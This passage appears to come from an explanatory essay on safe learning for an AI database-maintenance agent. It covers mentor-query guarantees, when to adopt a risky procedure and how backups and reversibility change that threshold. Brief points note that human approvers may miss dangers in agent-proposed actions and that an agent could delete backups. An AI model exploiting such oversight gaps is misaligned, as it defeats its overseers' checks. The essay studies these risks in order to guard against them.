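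In general, no agent can both avoid catastrophe and rarely ask its mentor for help. If the right action can change freely from one small group of situations to the next, an agent that rarely asks will have to guess in most groups. Over a long enough run, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The positive result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The second is that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a limit on how fast the risk can rise as the situations diverge. This limit serves the same purpose as the slope limit for the rover, but the agent doesn't need to know its value.

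The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and mostly follows it. Before acting, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random to keep improving the policy. An agent that will run for more rounds requires a closer match, which allows the total risk to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

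Help becomes rarer very slowly, however. Let n be the number of features that describe a situation. Apart from slowly changing terms, the guaranteed limit on the share of rounds with a question is proportional to

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

With one feature, this limit halves when the run is 64 times as long, but with ten features the run must be about 4.4 trillion times as long. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues improve the exponent to −1/(2n + 2), which reduces the multiple for ten features to about 4.2 million. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might ask for help far less often, so they are unsuitable for planning an engineer's working hours.

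The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn reward in a world where some steps can't be undone. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so if the agent falls into a trap in the first round, the reward it misses in every later round counts towards the shortfall. Even so, the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use because it takes too much computation and assumes a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. If the maintenance agent doesn't record file formats, a job with the dangerous old format will look familiar and the agent won't ask for help.

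The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the engineers use the fast procedure on every job, an agent that copies them perfectly has no regret but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 jobs. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

In these designs the mentor chooses the action instead of approving one the agent proposes. This matters because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated for them to think of, and may fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. For example, an engineer might approve a 200-line clean-up script that they would never have written.

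### How much suspicion is too much to start

Without a reliable mentor, the company has to decide whether its suspicion of the fast procedure is low enough to start using it. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyses this kind of decision for new equipment. It mentions Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787.

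In their simplest case, a good machine never breaks down and a bad one breaks down at a rate λ. Each breakdown costs h on average, and the safe machine costs s more per period than a good new one. Future costs are discounted at a rate r. A single user should run the new machine while the probability that it is bad is below

p* = (r + λ) × s / [(r × h + s) × λ]

and should switch to the safe machine for good after the first breakdown.

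For the maintenance agent, s is 0.2 and λ is 0.001. Let r also be 0.001, which is like expecting the work to last another 1,000 jobs. If the flaw exists, there is a 50% chance of an accident before the work ends. With L = 2,000, that accident costs 2,000 plus about 200 for using the slow procedure afterwards, so starting with the fast procedure has an expected cost of 1,100 × p. Starting with the slow one costs 200, so the two are equal when p is 18%. A company that looked only at the next job would stop using the fast procedure at 10%, because it would ignore the chance to switch back after an accident.

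Under this rule, every job without an accident lowers the company's suspicion, so a company that was right to start has no reason to stop until an accident happens. That is sensible if the company can survive the accident, but if the accident is final, it comes too late to act on, and the decision to start must rest on how suspicious the company was before the first job.

Other users can supply the missing warning. Under the formula, ten companies that share their results and split the costs of any accident can start when the probability of a flaw is as high as 55%. The company that has the accident benefits from this arrangement only if it survives to receive its share.

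### What caution costs, and how reversibility changes it

Refusing every irreversible risk also means missing some opportunities. The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a written guide to how an AI model should behave, includes an instruction to avoid drastic and irreversible actions. Its stated justification is that, although this will sometimes be the wrong choice, "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot".

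Some missed opportunities cannot be revisited, such as the chance to fix a security flaw before an attack. Some opportunities can also be discovered only by trying. A co-author of the *Curiosity* paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question.

Caution can also leave a danger in place, because nobody discovers the flaw in the fast procedure if the maintenance agent never uses it. If an emergency then forces the company to run 500 jobs overnight, and only the fast procedure can finish in time, the chance of at least one data loss is 39%. Testing the procedure a few thousand times on a copy beforehand would probably have revealed the flaw.

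The best reply to this objection is to make early mistakes reversible, so the company can learn without risking its survival. Suppose a permanent data loss closes the company at a cost of 100,000, restoring a backup costs 20, and the engineers again put the probability of the flaw at 5%. Putting the average cost of an accident into Keller and Rady's formula gives the following thresholds.

| Backup | Average cost of an accident | Highest acceptable probability of a flaw | Chance that the company closes if it starts at 5% |
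|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Restores 91.3% of losses | 8,718 | 4.5% | 0.22% |
| Restores 99% of losses | 1,020 | 33% | 0.025% |

The company shouldn't start without a backup, but it should start with one that works 99% of the time, even if making the backups costs up to about 0.17 per job. With that backup, the first accident will probably cost 20 and reveal the flaw. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents might be able to do without a mentor by learning from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone becomes careful about food after food poisoning. Their own model doesn't yet include this kind of learning.

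The middle row shows how much depends on the backup's quality. At a suspicion of 5%, a success rate of 91.3% is slightly too low. Practice restorations should therefore reproduce the conditions an accident would create. The true success rate could be close to zero if the agent can also delete the backups, or if corrupted records reach the backup before anyone notices them.

The company could instead test for the flaw on a faithful copy. About 2,600 clean jobs would lower its estimate of the flaw's probability from 5% to 0.4%, the threshold for working without a backup. Backups also protect against triggers that the copy lacks, so a careful company would run the tests first and still keep the backups for live work.

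Starting the live work on less valuable databases also helps, because an accident there might lose the company one customer instead of closing it. This works poorly when the danger appears only at full scale. The boy who wondered about flying could have jumped off a garden wall first, but he would have learned little about jumping off a roof.

Some actions can't be undone. If the agent emails a customer's records to the wrong address, restoring the database won't make them private again. The company can hold outgoing messages for an hour so that mistakes can be stopped, but this only works if someone checks the queue before the hour ends.
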